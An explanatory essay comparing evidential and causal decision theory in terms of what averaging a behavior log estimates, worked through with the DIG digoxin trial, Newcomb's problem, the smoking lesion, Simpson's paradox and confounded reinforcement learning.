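# Estimating action values from behavior logs: evidential and causal decision-making

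## Two ways to value an action, and what a behavior log records

Evidential decision theory and causal decision theory are two ways to value an action. In both, an agent should take the action with the highest expected payoff, but the two theories use different probabilities to calculate it. This difference matters in practice when an agent learns from records of what people or machines did in past cases and how each case turned out. The simplest way to estimate an action's value from such records is to average the payoffs that followed it. That average can make an action look bad only because of who tended to take it.

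The heart drug digoxin is a well-documented example. The DIG trial, which reported in 1997, randomly assigned 6,800 patients with heart failure to digoxin or a placebo. As it happened, 44% of them had already taken digoxin before they enrolled. Aguirre Dávila (2025), in *Observational vs. randomized analyses of digoxin-mortality in the DIG trial*, sorted the deaths both by random assignment and by this earlier use:

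| | Assigned digoxin | Assigned placebo | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took digoxin before the trial | 39.8% of 1,498 died | 40.2% of 1,519 died | 40.0% of 3,017 died |
| Had not taken it before | 30.8% of 1,899 died | 30.9% of 1,884 died | 30.9% of 3,783 died |
| All patients | 34.8% of 3,397 died | 35.1% of 3,403 died | 34.9% of 6,800 died |

The right-hand column resembles a record of ordinary prescribing, and in it digoxin appears to kill patients, since 40.0% of the earlier users died, against 30.9% of the others. The bottom row compares patients by random assignment, and the death rates there are almost the same. Earlier users fared badly whether or not they kept taking digoxin during the trial. Patients who first took the drug in the trial died no more often than the newcomers on placebo, which suggests that lasting harm from earlier doses does not explain the difference. Aguirre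 Dávila concludes that digoxin use in observational data is best treated as a marker of severe disease, and adds that statistical adjustment for the recorded differences between patients did not remove the bias.

Ordinary records do not always mislead in this direction. *Association is not causation*, a review of heart failure treatments, gathered 16 observational estimates for digoxin in mixed or unspecified types of heart failure. Seven linked the drug to higher mortality, seven were neutral and two were favorable. The randomized result has held up in a pooled analysis of DIG and two recent trials, one of them of the related drug digitoxin, described in *Digoxin Revisited* (Saad, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026). Across 9,013 patients, the drugs reduced episodes of worsening heart failure and had no significant effect on mortality.

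### What the log contains

A behavior log is a table of past cases. Each row gives the recorded context (X), the action taken (A) and the payoff that followed (R). In a hospital, X might be the patient's age and test results, A the prescription, and R whether the patient was alive three years later. In the recommendation setting of *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), each action is an item of content to recommend and the payoff is one or zero. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (2026) instead treats each case as a trajectory of states, actions and payoffs, in which the choice at any step can depend on everything that came before. But a single step is enough to distinguish the two decision theories, and most of the philosophical literature considers only single-step cases.

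The behavior policy is the process, human or machine, that chose the actions in the log. It is often called the logging policy in machine learning papers. Formally, it gives the probability of each action in each situation. An engineer who built the recommender knows these probabilities exactly, but nobody can write down the behavior policy of several hundred cardiologists.

What a learner can safely conclude from the log depends heavily on how those choices were made. If an engineer's program picks items at random, with odds that depend only on the recorded context, then any difference in what it shows two visitors with the same recorded context is due to chance. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the contrasting example of a doctor who chooses a treatment based partly on the patient's chart and partly on clinical intuition or private information missing from the chart.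 If these unrecorded factors also bear on how the patient fares, the usual estimates of how well another treatment policy would do are biased, because they mix the effect of the treatment with the effect of whatever the doctor noticed.

A confounder is a variable that influences both the action and the payoff. A doctor's loyalty to one manufacturer may affect the prescription, but it is not a confounder if it affects the patient's health only through the drug. Confounders mislead the learner when the log omits them, because the learner then can't compare actions taken under the same conditions. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) gives a driving example in which unrecorded road or weather conditions can affect both a driver's decision to brake and the chance of an accident. A learner with a log of such drives could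 find that braking is correlated with crashes and infer that a safe car should brake less.

### Two sets of weights

Write s for the hidden state: the facts that the agent cannot see, that are already settled when it acts, and that its action does not change. For digoxin, s is how sick the patient is at the time of the prescription. Each action has some expected payoff in each hidden state, E[R | s, a], and both theories take a weighted average of these payoffs. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, set out the two averages side by side. In terms of payoffs they are:

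EDT: E[R | A=a] = Σₛ P(s | a) · E[R | s, a]

CDT: E[R | do(a)] = Σₛ P(s) · E[R | s, a]

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) both value an action a by summing its expected payoffs across states, weighted by the probability of each state, and both choose the action with the highest value. EDT uses P(s | a), the probability of state s given that the agent takes action a, which gives the conditional action value. CDT uses P(s), the probability of the state without conditioning on the action. This gives the interventional action value, which is the expected payoff if an outside intervention set the action to a. With digoxin, the evidential weights for the drug come from the patients who took it, among whom severe disease is common, while the causal weights come from all patients.

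EDT descends from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory. *Newcomb Decision Problems and Causal Decision Theory* (1984), a Stanford dissertation, identifies his rule as maximizing conditional expected utility, where utility means how good an outcome is for the agent. CDT has several founders, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes what each contributed. In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed Robert Stalnaker's suggestion to replace the probability of a state given the act with the probability that the state would obtain if the agent performed the act. When the act has no influence on the state, the latter is just the probability of the state. Brian Skyrms (1980) avoided such conditionals by listing the possible combinations of factors outside the agent's influence and weighting each by its plain probability, as in the CDT sum above.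 David Lewis's 1981 version uses "dependency hypotheses", each a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does now. These versions of CDT give the same advice in all ordinary cases.

The dispute over which set of weights to use is about whether evidence that comes from one's own act should count in choosing that act. Everitt and colleagues report the usual argument for CDT, which is that an action under my own control should not change my beliefs about things it does not affect. The evidentialist can answer that if people in some hidden states are more likely to act this way than people in others, the action is informative about the hidden state, whatever causes what. This answer is hard to fault as a point about evidence. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some reason to expect heads on the next toss, even though the first toss has no influence on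 the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same example to support the causal view, concluding that deliberation should attend to what an act brings about and that a good decision aims at a good outcome rather than at signs of one.

The choice between the two sums often makes no difference. If the action carries no information about the hidden state, P(s | a) equals P(s) and the sums are equal. They are also equal for any action that yields the same reward in every hidden state.

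In both theories, the probabilities in the sum are the agent's own degrees of belief at the moment of choice. A learner that fills in P(s | a) with frequencies from a log therefore assumes that its own choice is related to the hidden state in the same way the logged choices were. This may be about right for a doctor who prescribes much as the logged doctors did, for much the same reasons, but it is wrong for a doctor who decides by tossing a coin. Even an evidentialist who knew about the coin would not use those frequencies.

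### What do(a) means

The expression do(a) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, motivates it with a barometer. Someone who reads a low pressure on the dial learns something about an approaching storm, but would learn nothing about the weather by forcing the needle to the same position. Ordinary conditioning on "the barometer reads x" does not distinguish these cases, so probability theory needs a further operation to represent forcing the needle.

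Pearl's proposal starts from a model in which each variable has its own mechanism, which produces its value from its direct causes and a random disturbance. Intervening on a variable overrides its mechanism and leaves the others unchanged. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) describes this as deleting the function that normally determines the variable, replacing it with a constant, and keeping the rest of the model the same. For example, forcing a barometer's needle to a reading cuts the link from air pressure to the dial but leaves the link from air pressure to storms in place.

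In a behavior log, the mechanism that normally produces the action is the behavior policy. If the hidden state influences the action, and both influence the payoff, the joint probability of a case is a product of three factors:

P(s, a, r) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(r | s, a)

The middle factor is the behavior policy as it depends on the hidden state. Now compare the two operations. To condition on the observation A=a, one keeps all three factors and divides by P(a). By Bayes' rule P(s) · P(a | s) / P(a) is P(s | a), so what remains is P(s | a) · P(r | s, a), and averaging payoffs over it gives the EDT sum. To compute the effect of do(a), one strikes out the middle factor. That leaves P(s) · P(r | s, a), and the same averaging gives the CDT sum. The whole difference between the theories, in this setting, is whether the behavior policy stays in the formula. (Pearl also draws the change of mechanism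 as an extra node pointing at the action, the intervention node.)

A randomized trial makes the same deletion physically. Because the DIG investigators assigned digoxin at random, a patient's condition could not influence whether the trial supplied the drug or the placebo. Every other process in the patient's body continued as before.

The two quantities are less alike than their notation suggests, and the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that the do-operator differs fundamentally from conditioning. In practice, they have different requirements. A long enough log determines the conditional probabilities of everything in it, but Everitt and colleagues note that the do-operator is defined only once a causal graph has been specified, that is, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. Suppose a log did record severity, and severe disease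 and digoxin were correlated in it. The data would fit both a graph in which sickness leads to the prescription and one in which the drug makes people sick. Withholding digoxin would leave severity unchanged under the first graph and reduce it under the second. More rows would not show which graph is right unless the log records which came first, or something else outside the probabilities distinguishes the graphs.

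### The smoking lesion and Newcomb's problem

A standard thought experiment in philosophy has the same structure as the digoxin case. In it, smoking does not cause cancer, but some people have a lesion that both causes cancer and makes them likely to smoke, so smokers get cancer more often than other people do. An agent who would enjoy smoking, and who does not know whether she has the lesion, is deciding whether to smoke. EDT, applied directly, recommends abstaining because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. CDT recommends smoking because her decision does not affect whether she has the lesion, so its probability is the same either way. Most people who consider the case think CDT gives the right answer, although evidentialists have replies based on what she already knows about her own urges.

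In the smoking example, readers have to ignore the fact that smoking causes lung cancer. Everitt and colleagues find this confusing and instead use the toxoplasmosis problem, in which a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and has unpleasant side effects. Somebody hands the agent a kitten, which would be nice to pet. Under EDT, the agent should not pet it, because people with the parasite are more likely to pet kittens. CDT favors petting it because doing so does not give anyone the parasite, and Everitt and colleagues agree with CDT here.

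They include the case as a counterweight to Newcomb's problem, a more famous case that Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. In it, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. EDT recommends taking the opaque box alone, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there. CDT recommends taking both, because the choice cannot change the opaque box's contents and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way.

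Intuition doesn't favor CDT as clearly here as in the previous case. Defenders of one-boxing observe that one-boxers end up richer, and causal decision theorists respond that the setup happens to reward irrationality. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which 31.4% favored two boxes, 21.3% favored one, and nearly half gave neither answer.

Newcomb's problem can arise even when the predictor is barely better than chance. With these sums of money, EDT favors one box if the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05% for each choice the agent might make. The problem requires only a hidden state that affects the payoff, that the action does not influence, and that is more probable given one action than another. Everitt and colleagues suggest that mild versions arise all the time, as when employers judge whether an employee is trustworthy or parents guess at their children's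 intentions.

The lesion and parasite cases meet the same condition, although a biological cause of the behavior links the action to the hidden state in those cases, rather than a forecast of the choice as in Newcomb's problem. A behavior log does not record this difference. If a casino ran Newcomb's game for years and logged the results, the average payoff would be close to a million dollars in the one-box rows and slightly above a thousand in the two-box rows. Evidential and causal decision theorists would both accept those averages.

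## How averaging a log yields the evidential value of an action

Anyone who averaged the casino's records would get the same numbers. Probability theory shows that these averages estimate conditional expectations, as do averages from other logs, however the actions in them were chosen.

### From averages to conditional expectations

Take a log of n rows and ignore the recorded context for now. The estimate for action a is the total payoff in the rows with that action, divided by the number of those rows:

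mean payoff after a = [ (1/n) Σᵢ Rᵢ · 1(Aᵢ=a) ] / [ (1/n) Σᵢ 1(Aᵢ=a) ]

Here 1(Aᵢ=a) equals one if row i contains action a and zero otherwise. If the rows are independent draws from a single distribution and payoffs have a finite mean, then by the law of large numbers the numerator approaches E[R · 1(A=a)] and the denominator approaches P(A=a) as the log grows. If P(A=a) is positive, the mean therefore converges to the ratio of these limits, which is by definition the conditional action value E[R | A=a].

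This derivation holds whatever people's reasons for taking the action, so a longer log does not remove confounding. In the DIG figures, the death rate among earlier digoxin users is 40.0%, with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. The nine-point difference between their death rate and that of the other patients is nearly eight times the standard error of the difference. Ten times as many records of the same kind would only make the estimate of that difference more precise.

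The sampling conditions can fail. If doctors change their prescribing habits halfway through the log, the rows no longer come from one distribution, and the average mixes the old habits with the new. If nobody ever took action a, the ratio is zero over zero.

Most learners can't keep a separate average for every action in every context, because there are too many contexts. They instead fit a function f(X, A) to the payoffs by minimizing the average squared error. Write m(X, A) for the conditional expectation E[R | X, A]. The expected squared error then splits into two parts:

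E[(R − f(X, A))²] = E[(R − m(X, A))²] + E[(m(X, A) − f(X, A))²]

The cross term vanishes because R − m averages to zero at every value of X and A. The remaining term containing R does not depend on f, and the other term reaches its minimum of zero when f equals m. A flexible enough model with enough data therefore approaches E[R | X, A]. A model that is too rigid, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, approaches the best approximation it can represent.

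It remains to choose an action. An agent with no recorded context that picks the action with the highest estimate is, in the limit of a long log, solving

argmaxₐ E[R | A=a]

This is the EDT formula. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) starts from the same definition, with utility in place of payoff. If the log also records context, an agent that has observed context x follows EDT by choosing the action a that maximizes E[R | X=x, A=a].

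### The gap between the two values

Subtracting the CDT sum from the EDT sum gives the error that a learner makes if it reads the conditional action value as an interventional one:

E[R | A=a] − E[R | do(a)] = Σₛ E[R | s, a] · (P(s | a) − P(s))

The sign of the gap depends on which states become more probable given the action. By Bayes' rule, P(s | a) − P(s) equals P(s) · (P(a | s) − P(a)) / P(a), and substituting this into the sum gives a more compact form:

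gap = Cov(E[R | S, a], P(a | S)) / P(a)

The covariance is taken over the hidden state S. It is positive if the behavior policy tends to choose action a in states where a yields high reward, and averaging the log then overestimates the action's value. It is negative if the policy tends to choose a in states where a yields low reward, as when doctors give digoxin to their sickest patients.

*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example from the video game Pong of an action whose value is overstated. An expert program tends to hit the ball toward the center only when its opponent is in a corner and can't return the shot. A learner that watches these games without seeing the opponent will overrate center shots.

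Suppose the opponent is in a corner in 20% of rallies, and a center shot wins the point 90% of the time in those rallies and 10% of the time in the others. If the expert plays center shots only when the opponent is cornered, center shots in the log win 90% of the time. A player who hit every ball to the center would win 0.2 · 0.9 + 0.8 · 0.1, or 26% of the time. The gap formula gives the difference between these two win rates: 0.9 · (1 − 0.2) + 0.1 · (0 − 0.8) = 0.64.

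A gap between an action's log average and its causal value does not always lead to a bad decision. For two actions a and b, the difference between their log averages is the causal difference plus the difference between their gaps. If the log inflates both actions by the same amount, the learner overestimates both but still picks the better one. The ranking reverses only when the difference between the gaps is larger than the causal difference and opposite in sign. Digoxin had almost no effect on deaths in the DIG trial, so even a small difference between the gaps could have determined which action ranked higher.

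### The argument in three premises

These steps are the core of an argument that an agent trained on a behavior log follows EDT. The full argument has three premises:

1. The estimate that the agent computes from the log converges to the conditional action value.
2. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate.
3. The agent treats its own choice as an event of the same kind as the choices in the log, so that it can use the log's P(s | a) as the probability of s given that it does a itself.

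The convergence premise is a mathematical result that holds for averages and flexible regressions under the sampling conditions above. It also covers some methods meant to correct for the behavior policy. Importance sampling, for example, divides each logged payoff by the probability of the action that preceded it. If the learner had P(a | s), the probability of the action given the hidden state, dividing by it would cancel the behavior policy and leave the interventional action value. But a learner without access to s or any recorded context can only divide by P(a), which gives E[R | A=a] again. Recording some context may not solve the problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that importance sampling is biased under hidden confounding because the probability of an action given the recorded state differs from the probability with which the logged agent chose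 it.

Whether the maximization premise is true depends on how the agent is designed. It is true of a greedy agent, but not of one that sometimes explores at random or of the algorithm that Li and colleagues propose, which maximizes a worst-case value instead. Since an engineer can make the premise true with a line of code, disputing it is not a promising way to challenge the argument.

Convergence and maximization together establish that the agent picks whatever EDT would recommend if the agent's degrees of belief matched the frequencies in the log. But an agent with accurate beliefs about itself might not accept those frequencies. Sjölander allows for this mismatch by giving each agent a subjective model m of the population it belongs to. He defines an EDT agent as one that maximizes E(U | A=a; m), where U is utility, and complains that decision theorists often leave the distinction between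 subjective and objective expectations implicit. Premise 3 rules out this mismatch by assuming that the agent's own case is one more draw from the logged population, with its action produced in the same way as the others.

This is the weakest premise, and the agent's own method of choosing can be a reason to doubt it, as it was for the doctor who tossed a coin. In the setting that Liao and colleagues study, an unrecorded factor can influence the logged actions, but the learner has to deploy a policy that chooses actions using only the recorded context. Under such a policy, the right probability for the hidden state is P(s | x), whichever action the policy picks.

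The more strictly an agent obeys the maximization premise, the less its choice resembles those in the log. Human deliberation may be less isolated from other influences. For example, a lesion may still affect a smoker's decision through her cravings, even if she has studied the statistics.

Convergence and maximization are enough to predict what a log-trained agent will do. Premise 3 is also needed to show that the agent's choice is correct according to EDT when applied to its actual situation.

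### Oesterheld and the law of effect

In the short note *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, Oesterheld (2018) argues that an agent that learns by a simple procedure, often called the law of effect, ends up following EDT. When the agent faces a Newcomb-like problem, it takes the action that high rewards have followed in past problems with a similar structure. It can do this even though nobody observes what reward a different action would have produced, which might seem to make decision theories untestable.

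He calls the result trivial to prove and gives two reasons for stating it. People often find it surprising that EDT amounts to doing what has worked well in the past. The result also helps explain how the simple decision rules used in artificial intelligence behave in Newcomb-like problems, and how one could build a chosen decision theory into a standard system.

In everyday use, "worked well" suggests that the action caused the good result, but the note defines it as being followed by high rewards. In this sense, avoiding digoxin "worked well" for the patients in the DIG trial who had not taken it before, although avoiding the drug did not keep them alive. A causal decision theorist can therefore accept Oesterheld's result as a description of the learner and still reject the actions the learner recommends.

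The condition that past problems have a "similar structure" also serves as premise 3. If the similarity includes how the players came to choose, the present case belongs with the earlier ones, and their averages are relevant to it. But if only the boxes and payoffs are similar, the agent may be related to the hidden state differently from the earlier players.

*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports an early experiment in which unmodified reinforcement learning agents facing Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma learned the actions that maximize expected utility. It suggests using techniques from causal decision theory where that outcome is undesirable. Oesterheld was more cautious in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (2019), published a year after his note. He leaves open which decision theory,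 if any, describes current reinforcement learning algorithms, and cites both the experiment and the note as preliminary work.

That caution was justified, because the answer depends on what the predictor can foresee. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, distinguish a predictor that forecasts the action itself from one that knows only the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses each action. If the predictor forecasts the action accurately, one-boxing is followed by more money, and the law of effect favors it. If the predictor knows only the policy and the agent randomizes, the action the agent draws gives no further information about the opaque box. Averages collected under one fixed policy then favor taking both boxes. The agent is still estimating a conditional expectation, but here it equals the interventional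 one.

### Actions as indexes

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. Someone from this field might object that its action values were never evidential in the first place. The central quantity is Q(x, a), the expected total payoff from taking action a in the recorded state x and then following a policy π. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, write it in the usual way, which in the present notation is

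Q(x, a) = E_π[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … | X₁=x, A₁=a]

The discount factor γ, a number between zero and one, gives later payoffs less weight. According to *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), practitioners of reinforcement learning leave the agent out of the probabilistic model and treat it as an external process. The action after the vertical bar is then an index that selects one distribution from a family, not a random variable, although the notation looks like ordinary conditioning. Because the action has no probability, we can't use Bayes' rule to infer anything about the hidden state from it, and there is no P(s | a) that could differ from P(s).

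The decision theory of the statistician Leonard Savage has the same form. As Everitt and colleagues present it, a function takes an action a and returns a probability distribution Pₐ over outcomes, and the agent maximizes its expected payoff under Pₐ. They also show that this form is compatible with both EDT and CDT, since setting Pₐ to P(· | a) yields EDT and setting it to P(· | do(a)) yields CDT.

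Newcomb's problem shows that an index need not be causal. Bell and colleagues observe that the version with an action predictor fits into a regular Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which payoffs and next states depend on the current state and action. In this model, "one box" is an index that selects a distribution in which the million dollars is likely. An action that caused the money to be in the box would be represented in the same way.

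When a learner treats the action as an index, the quantity it estimates therefore depends on how the data arose. Suppose the learner chose every logged action itself, using only the recorded context and random draws independent of everything else. Then P(a | x, s) equals P(a | x), and by Bayes' rule P(s | x, a) equals P(s | x). Every bracket in the gap formula, applied within a context, is therefore zero, and the average payoff after an action is its interventional value. Bareinboim and colleagues likewise expand Q(x, a) into interventional payoffs and transitions, with a policy that sets each action from the recorded state.

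They distinguish learning by "doing", in which the agent sets the actions, from learning by "seeing", in which it receives a record of another agent's behavior. For a one-step problem learned by seeing, they equate the conditional and interventional distributions only after assuming that no unmeasured confounder affects both the action and the reward. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) explains that in medicine, this assumption would require the data to capture all the information that clinicians use to make treatment decisions.

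Without such an assumption, the estimate can differ from the value that the index reading describes. A learner with a hospital's records may intend Q(x, a) to mean the payoff from setting the treatment to a. But the treatment in those records was a random variable with causes of its own, and the average converges to E[R | X=x, A=a] whether or not the learner calls the action an index.

A log can also be confounded even if the learner produced it. If a robot steered by camera but saved only its map coordinates, its driving log is confounded because the camera images influenced both the steering and the result. Someone else's log, however, can be safe to average within contexts, as with the engineer's program that picked items at random.

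### Estimating transitions by counting

Confounding can also enter through the states that follow an action, even if the immediate payoffs are correct. Many learners estimate a model of their environment by counting. Let N(x, a) be the number of times the log shows action a in recorded state x, and let N(x, a, x′) be the number of times state x′ came next. In a long log,

N(x, a, x′) / N(x, a) → P(x′ | x, a) = Σₛ P(s | x, a) · P(x′ | x, a, s)

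The same argument about averages applies here, with a payoff of one when x′ follows and zero otherwise. To predict what would happen if it set the action, a planner needs to weight each hidden state by P(s | x) instead of P(s | x, a). In hospital records, patients on digoxin might move to intensive care more often because they were sicker when they got the drug. A model built from the counts would then predict that giving digoxin makes intensive care more likely, and a planner using that model would avoid the drug even if its immediate payoff looked fine.

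Planners usually use the Bellman equation, which sets an action's value equal to its immediate payoff plus the discounted value of the states that may follow. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that the equation gives a policy's value only if it uses interventional transition probabilities. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, call conventional model learning "fundamentally inconsistent" when a hidden context confounds the data. In statistics, an inconsistent estimator need not approach the right answer however much data it gets.

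Q-learning, one of the most widely used methods, avoids building an explicit model but has the same problem. After each logged step from x to x′ with action a and payoff r, it updates its estimate:

Q(x, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(x, a) + α · (r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(x′, a′))

The learning rate α determines how far the new observation moves the old estimate. Only rows with action a in state x change Q(x, a), so the estimate is a running average over the cases where the logged agent chose a. Deep Q-networks replace the table of estimates with a neural network trained to minimize squared error, and the regression argument applies to them.

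Errors can also build up over time. If the estimated payoff at each step is wrong by at most δ and the transitions are correct, the estimated long-run value can be wrong by as much as δ / (1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.9, that is 10δ. Confounded transitions can increase the error further.

Li and colleagues tested deep Q-networks on their Pong example. They hid the opponent and the score from the learners, but the expert that produced the recorded games saw the full screen. Two networks trained on these recordings, one with a memory component, failed to learn an effective policy. A third network, which played the masked game directly, also failed. Li and colleagues conclude that the confounded recordings made learning worse. But the third network's failure shows that the masked game was hard even without the recordings, and the performance curves of the standard networks overlap.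 The experiment is therefore better evidence that standard methods fail in this setting than that confounding alone explains the failure.

The theoretical problem does not depend on that experiment. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that different confounded environments can produce the same logged transitions and still respond differently to an intervention. In the invented Pong example above, center shots win 90% of the time against a cornered opponent and 10% of the time otherwise. In a second version, they could win 90% of the time wherever the opponent stands. The expert plays them only against a cornered opponent, so both versions produce the same log. But a player who always hit to the center would win 26% of points in the first version and 90% in the second, and no method of averaging the log would show which version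 produced it.

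## The smoking lesion worked out as a data set

In the Pong example, the value of center shots can't be determined from the log alone. The smoking lesion problem states what causes what, so a single table is enough to compute each action's evidential and causal values and the difference between them.

The example log covers 1,000 people, 200 of whom have the lesion. Smokers make up 160 of the people with the lesion and 160 of the 800 without it. Half of the people with the lesion get cancer, as do 5% of those without it, and within each group the rate is the same for smokers and nonsmokers. The counts below match these rates exactly, so chance plays no part in the results.

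| | Smokers | Non-smokers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lesion | 80 of 160 got cancer (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Without the lesion | 8 of 160 (5%) | 32 of 640 (5%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| All | 88 of 320 (27.5%) | 52 of 680 (7.65%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) |

Smoking is worth +10 and cancer −100, and the two values are added together. A smoker without cancer gets +10, a smoker with cancer −90, a non-smoker with cancer −100, and a non-smoker without cancer 0.

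### One table, two rankings

The conditional action values come from the bottom row:

E[R | smoke] = 10 − 100 · 0.275 = −17.5

E[R | refrain] = −100 · 0.0765 = −7.65

A learner that averages the payoffs after each action will therefore refrain, and it will consider refraining better by about 9.85. (Evidentialists reply that a column for each person's urge to smoke would change these figures.)

Now suppose a government made all 1,000 people smoke. The same 200 people would have the lesion, and half of them would get cancer, along with 40 of the others. If the government banned smoking instead, the number of cancer cases would again be 140. The cancer rate is 14% either way, which gives the interventional values:

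E[R | do(smoke)] = 10 − 14 = −4

E[R | do(refrain)] = −14

The 14% is an adjusted rate, which weights the cancer rates with and without the lesion by each group's share of the whole population (0.2 · 50% + 0.8 · 5%). The smokers' 27.5% weights the same two rates equally, because half of the smokers have the lesion (0.5 · 50% + 0.5 · 5%). Only 5.9% of the non-smokers have it. The adjustment can't be computed from a log that omits the lesion column, because such a log contains only the bottom row of the table.

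The gap formula gives the same error for smoking. With only two hidden states, the covariance is the product of the two groups' shares, the difference between their payoffs from smoking (−40 with the lesion, +5 without) and the difference between their smoking rates:

gap for smoking = 0.2 · 0.8 · (−40 − 5) · (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.32 = −13.5

The log average for smoking is −17.5, but the actual value is −4, so the log average undervalues smoking by 13.5. For refraining, the formula gives +6.35, so the log average overvalues it by that amount. The two errors total 19.85, more than the 10 points by which smoking is actually better, so the log average wrongly ranks refraining above smoking.

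The causal figures are the relevant ones for someone advising the whole population. Sjölander uses this idea to compare decision theories. He imagines a policy-maker who can make everyone follow one theory, and he ranks the theories by the average utility that would result. He proves that CDT never does worse than EDT if the agents have correct models of the averages they use and a theory affects utility only through the acts it leads to. In this data set, CDT agents would all smoke and average −4, while EDT agents would all refrain and average −14.

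An evidentialist could object that imposing a theory on people is itself an intervention, so the test favors CDT from the start. But Sjölander finds that EDT does better on this test in Newcomb's problem if an agent's decision theory influences the prediction strongly enough.

### Simpson's paradox

Within each group, the average payoff is higher for smokers:

| | Smoking | Refraining | Advantage of smoking |
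|---|---|---|---|
| With the lesion | −40 | −50 | +10 |
| Without the lesion | +5 | −5 | +10 |
| Whole log | −17.5 | −7.65 | −9.85 |

This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a whole population disappears or reverses when we divide it into groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) traces the phenomenon to Karl Pearson in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903, although the name comes from a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) reports that all three described associations that disappear, and that a full reversal first appeared in a 1934 book by Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel.

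In the log as a whole, smokers get cancer more often than non-smokers, but this association vanishes within each group, where the rates are the same. Smokers' payoffs are lower overall but higher within each group, so that association reverses. Associations between two effects of a common cause typically vanish in this way. In the encyclopedia's example, people who sleep in their clothes often wake up with headaches, but the correlation disappears among people who drank equally heavily the night before.

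The payoffs reverse because half of the smokers have the lesion and almost none of the non-smokers do. Comparing the two groups is therefore largely a comparison of people who have the lesion with people who don't. The lesion lowers the payoff by 45 points on average, and the pleasure of smoking is too small to make up the difference.

Reversals may be rare in arbitrary data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman (2009) that put the probability of one at no more than 3%, but it questions whether their sampling assumptions suit real data. They don't suit a behavior log very well, because when people choose actions for reasons that also bear on the outcome, the groups become unbalanced in the way a reversal requires.

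The combined table is sometimes the right one to use, even when a more detailed table is available. Pearl credits Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick with showing in 1981 that, with the same numbers, the split table can be right in one context and the combined table in another. Suppose the extra column in the smoking log recorded lung damage that smoking causes, instead of a lesion that comes first, and that smoking and cancer have no common cause. Every count stays the same, but if everyone smoked, half of them would now develop the damage and 27.5% would get cancer. If nobody smoked, 7.65% would get cancer. The combined table then gives the correct causal values, −17.5 for smoking and −7.65 for refraining, and both theories recommend refraining.

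EDT gives the same advice under both stories. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes that in the 1950s, tobacco companies promoted the idea that a genetic disposition causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, assuming that people who believed it would keep smoking. The textbook argues that under EDT, those people should have quit anyway. In its example, smoking is worth 1 and cancer −10, and the probability of cancer is 80% for smokers and 20% for others. The conditional values are therefore −7 for smoking and −2 for refraining, whether smoking causes the cancer or merely indicates a predisposition.

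Splitting the data by further columns can reverse a ranking again. In Pearl's illustration, students who smoke get higher grades than non-smokers overall, lower grades than non-smokers of the same age, and higher grades than non-smokers of the same age and parental income. Splitting by lesion is enough in the smoking data only because the example rules out any other link between smoking and cancer.

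### The sure-thing principle

A woman who does not know whether she has the lesion could reason that she should smoke, because she is better off smoking with or without it. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), a causal agent named Carl argues along these lines.

Leonard Savage called this form of argument the sure-thing principle in 1954. His example was a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Democrat would win the next presidential election, and would also buy it if he knew the Republican would win. Savage concluded that the man should buy even though he doesn't know who will win, and said he knew of no other principle of its kind that people accept so readily.

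Pearl, in *The Sure-Thing Principle* (2016), argues that the principle holds for acts and fails for observations. The log shows how it fails for observations. Suppose you hope that a stranger in the log did well. If you know that he has the lesion, you should hope to hear that he smokes, because −40 is better than −50. The same is true if you know that he lacks the lesion. But if you don't know whether he has it, you should hope to hear that he doesn't smoke, because that makes the lesion much less likely. An agent who follows EDT values his own act in the same way as news about a stranger.

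Even for acts, the principle needs a condition. Richard Jeffrey changed Savage's story so that the election is for mayor and the businessman believes buying the property would help the Democrat win. In Pearl's retelling, the man also thinks a Democratic mayor would be a disaster for the city. Buying could then be a good deal after the election, whoever wins, but a terrible one before it. Jeffrey therefore applied the principle only where the states are independent of the acts.

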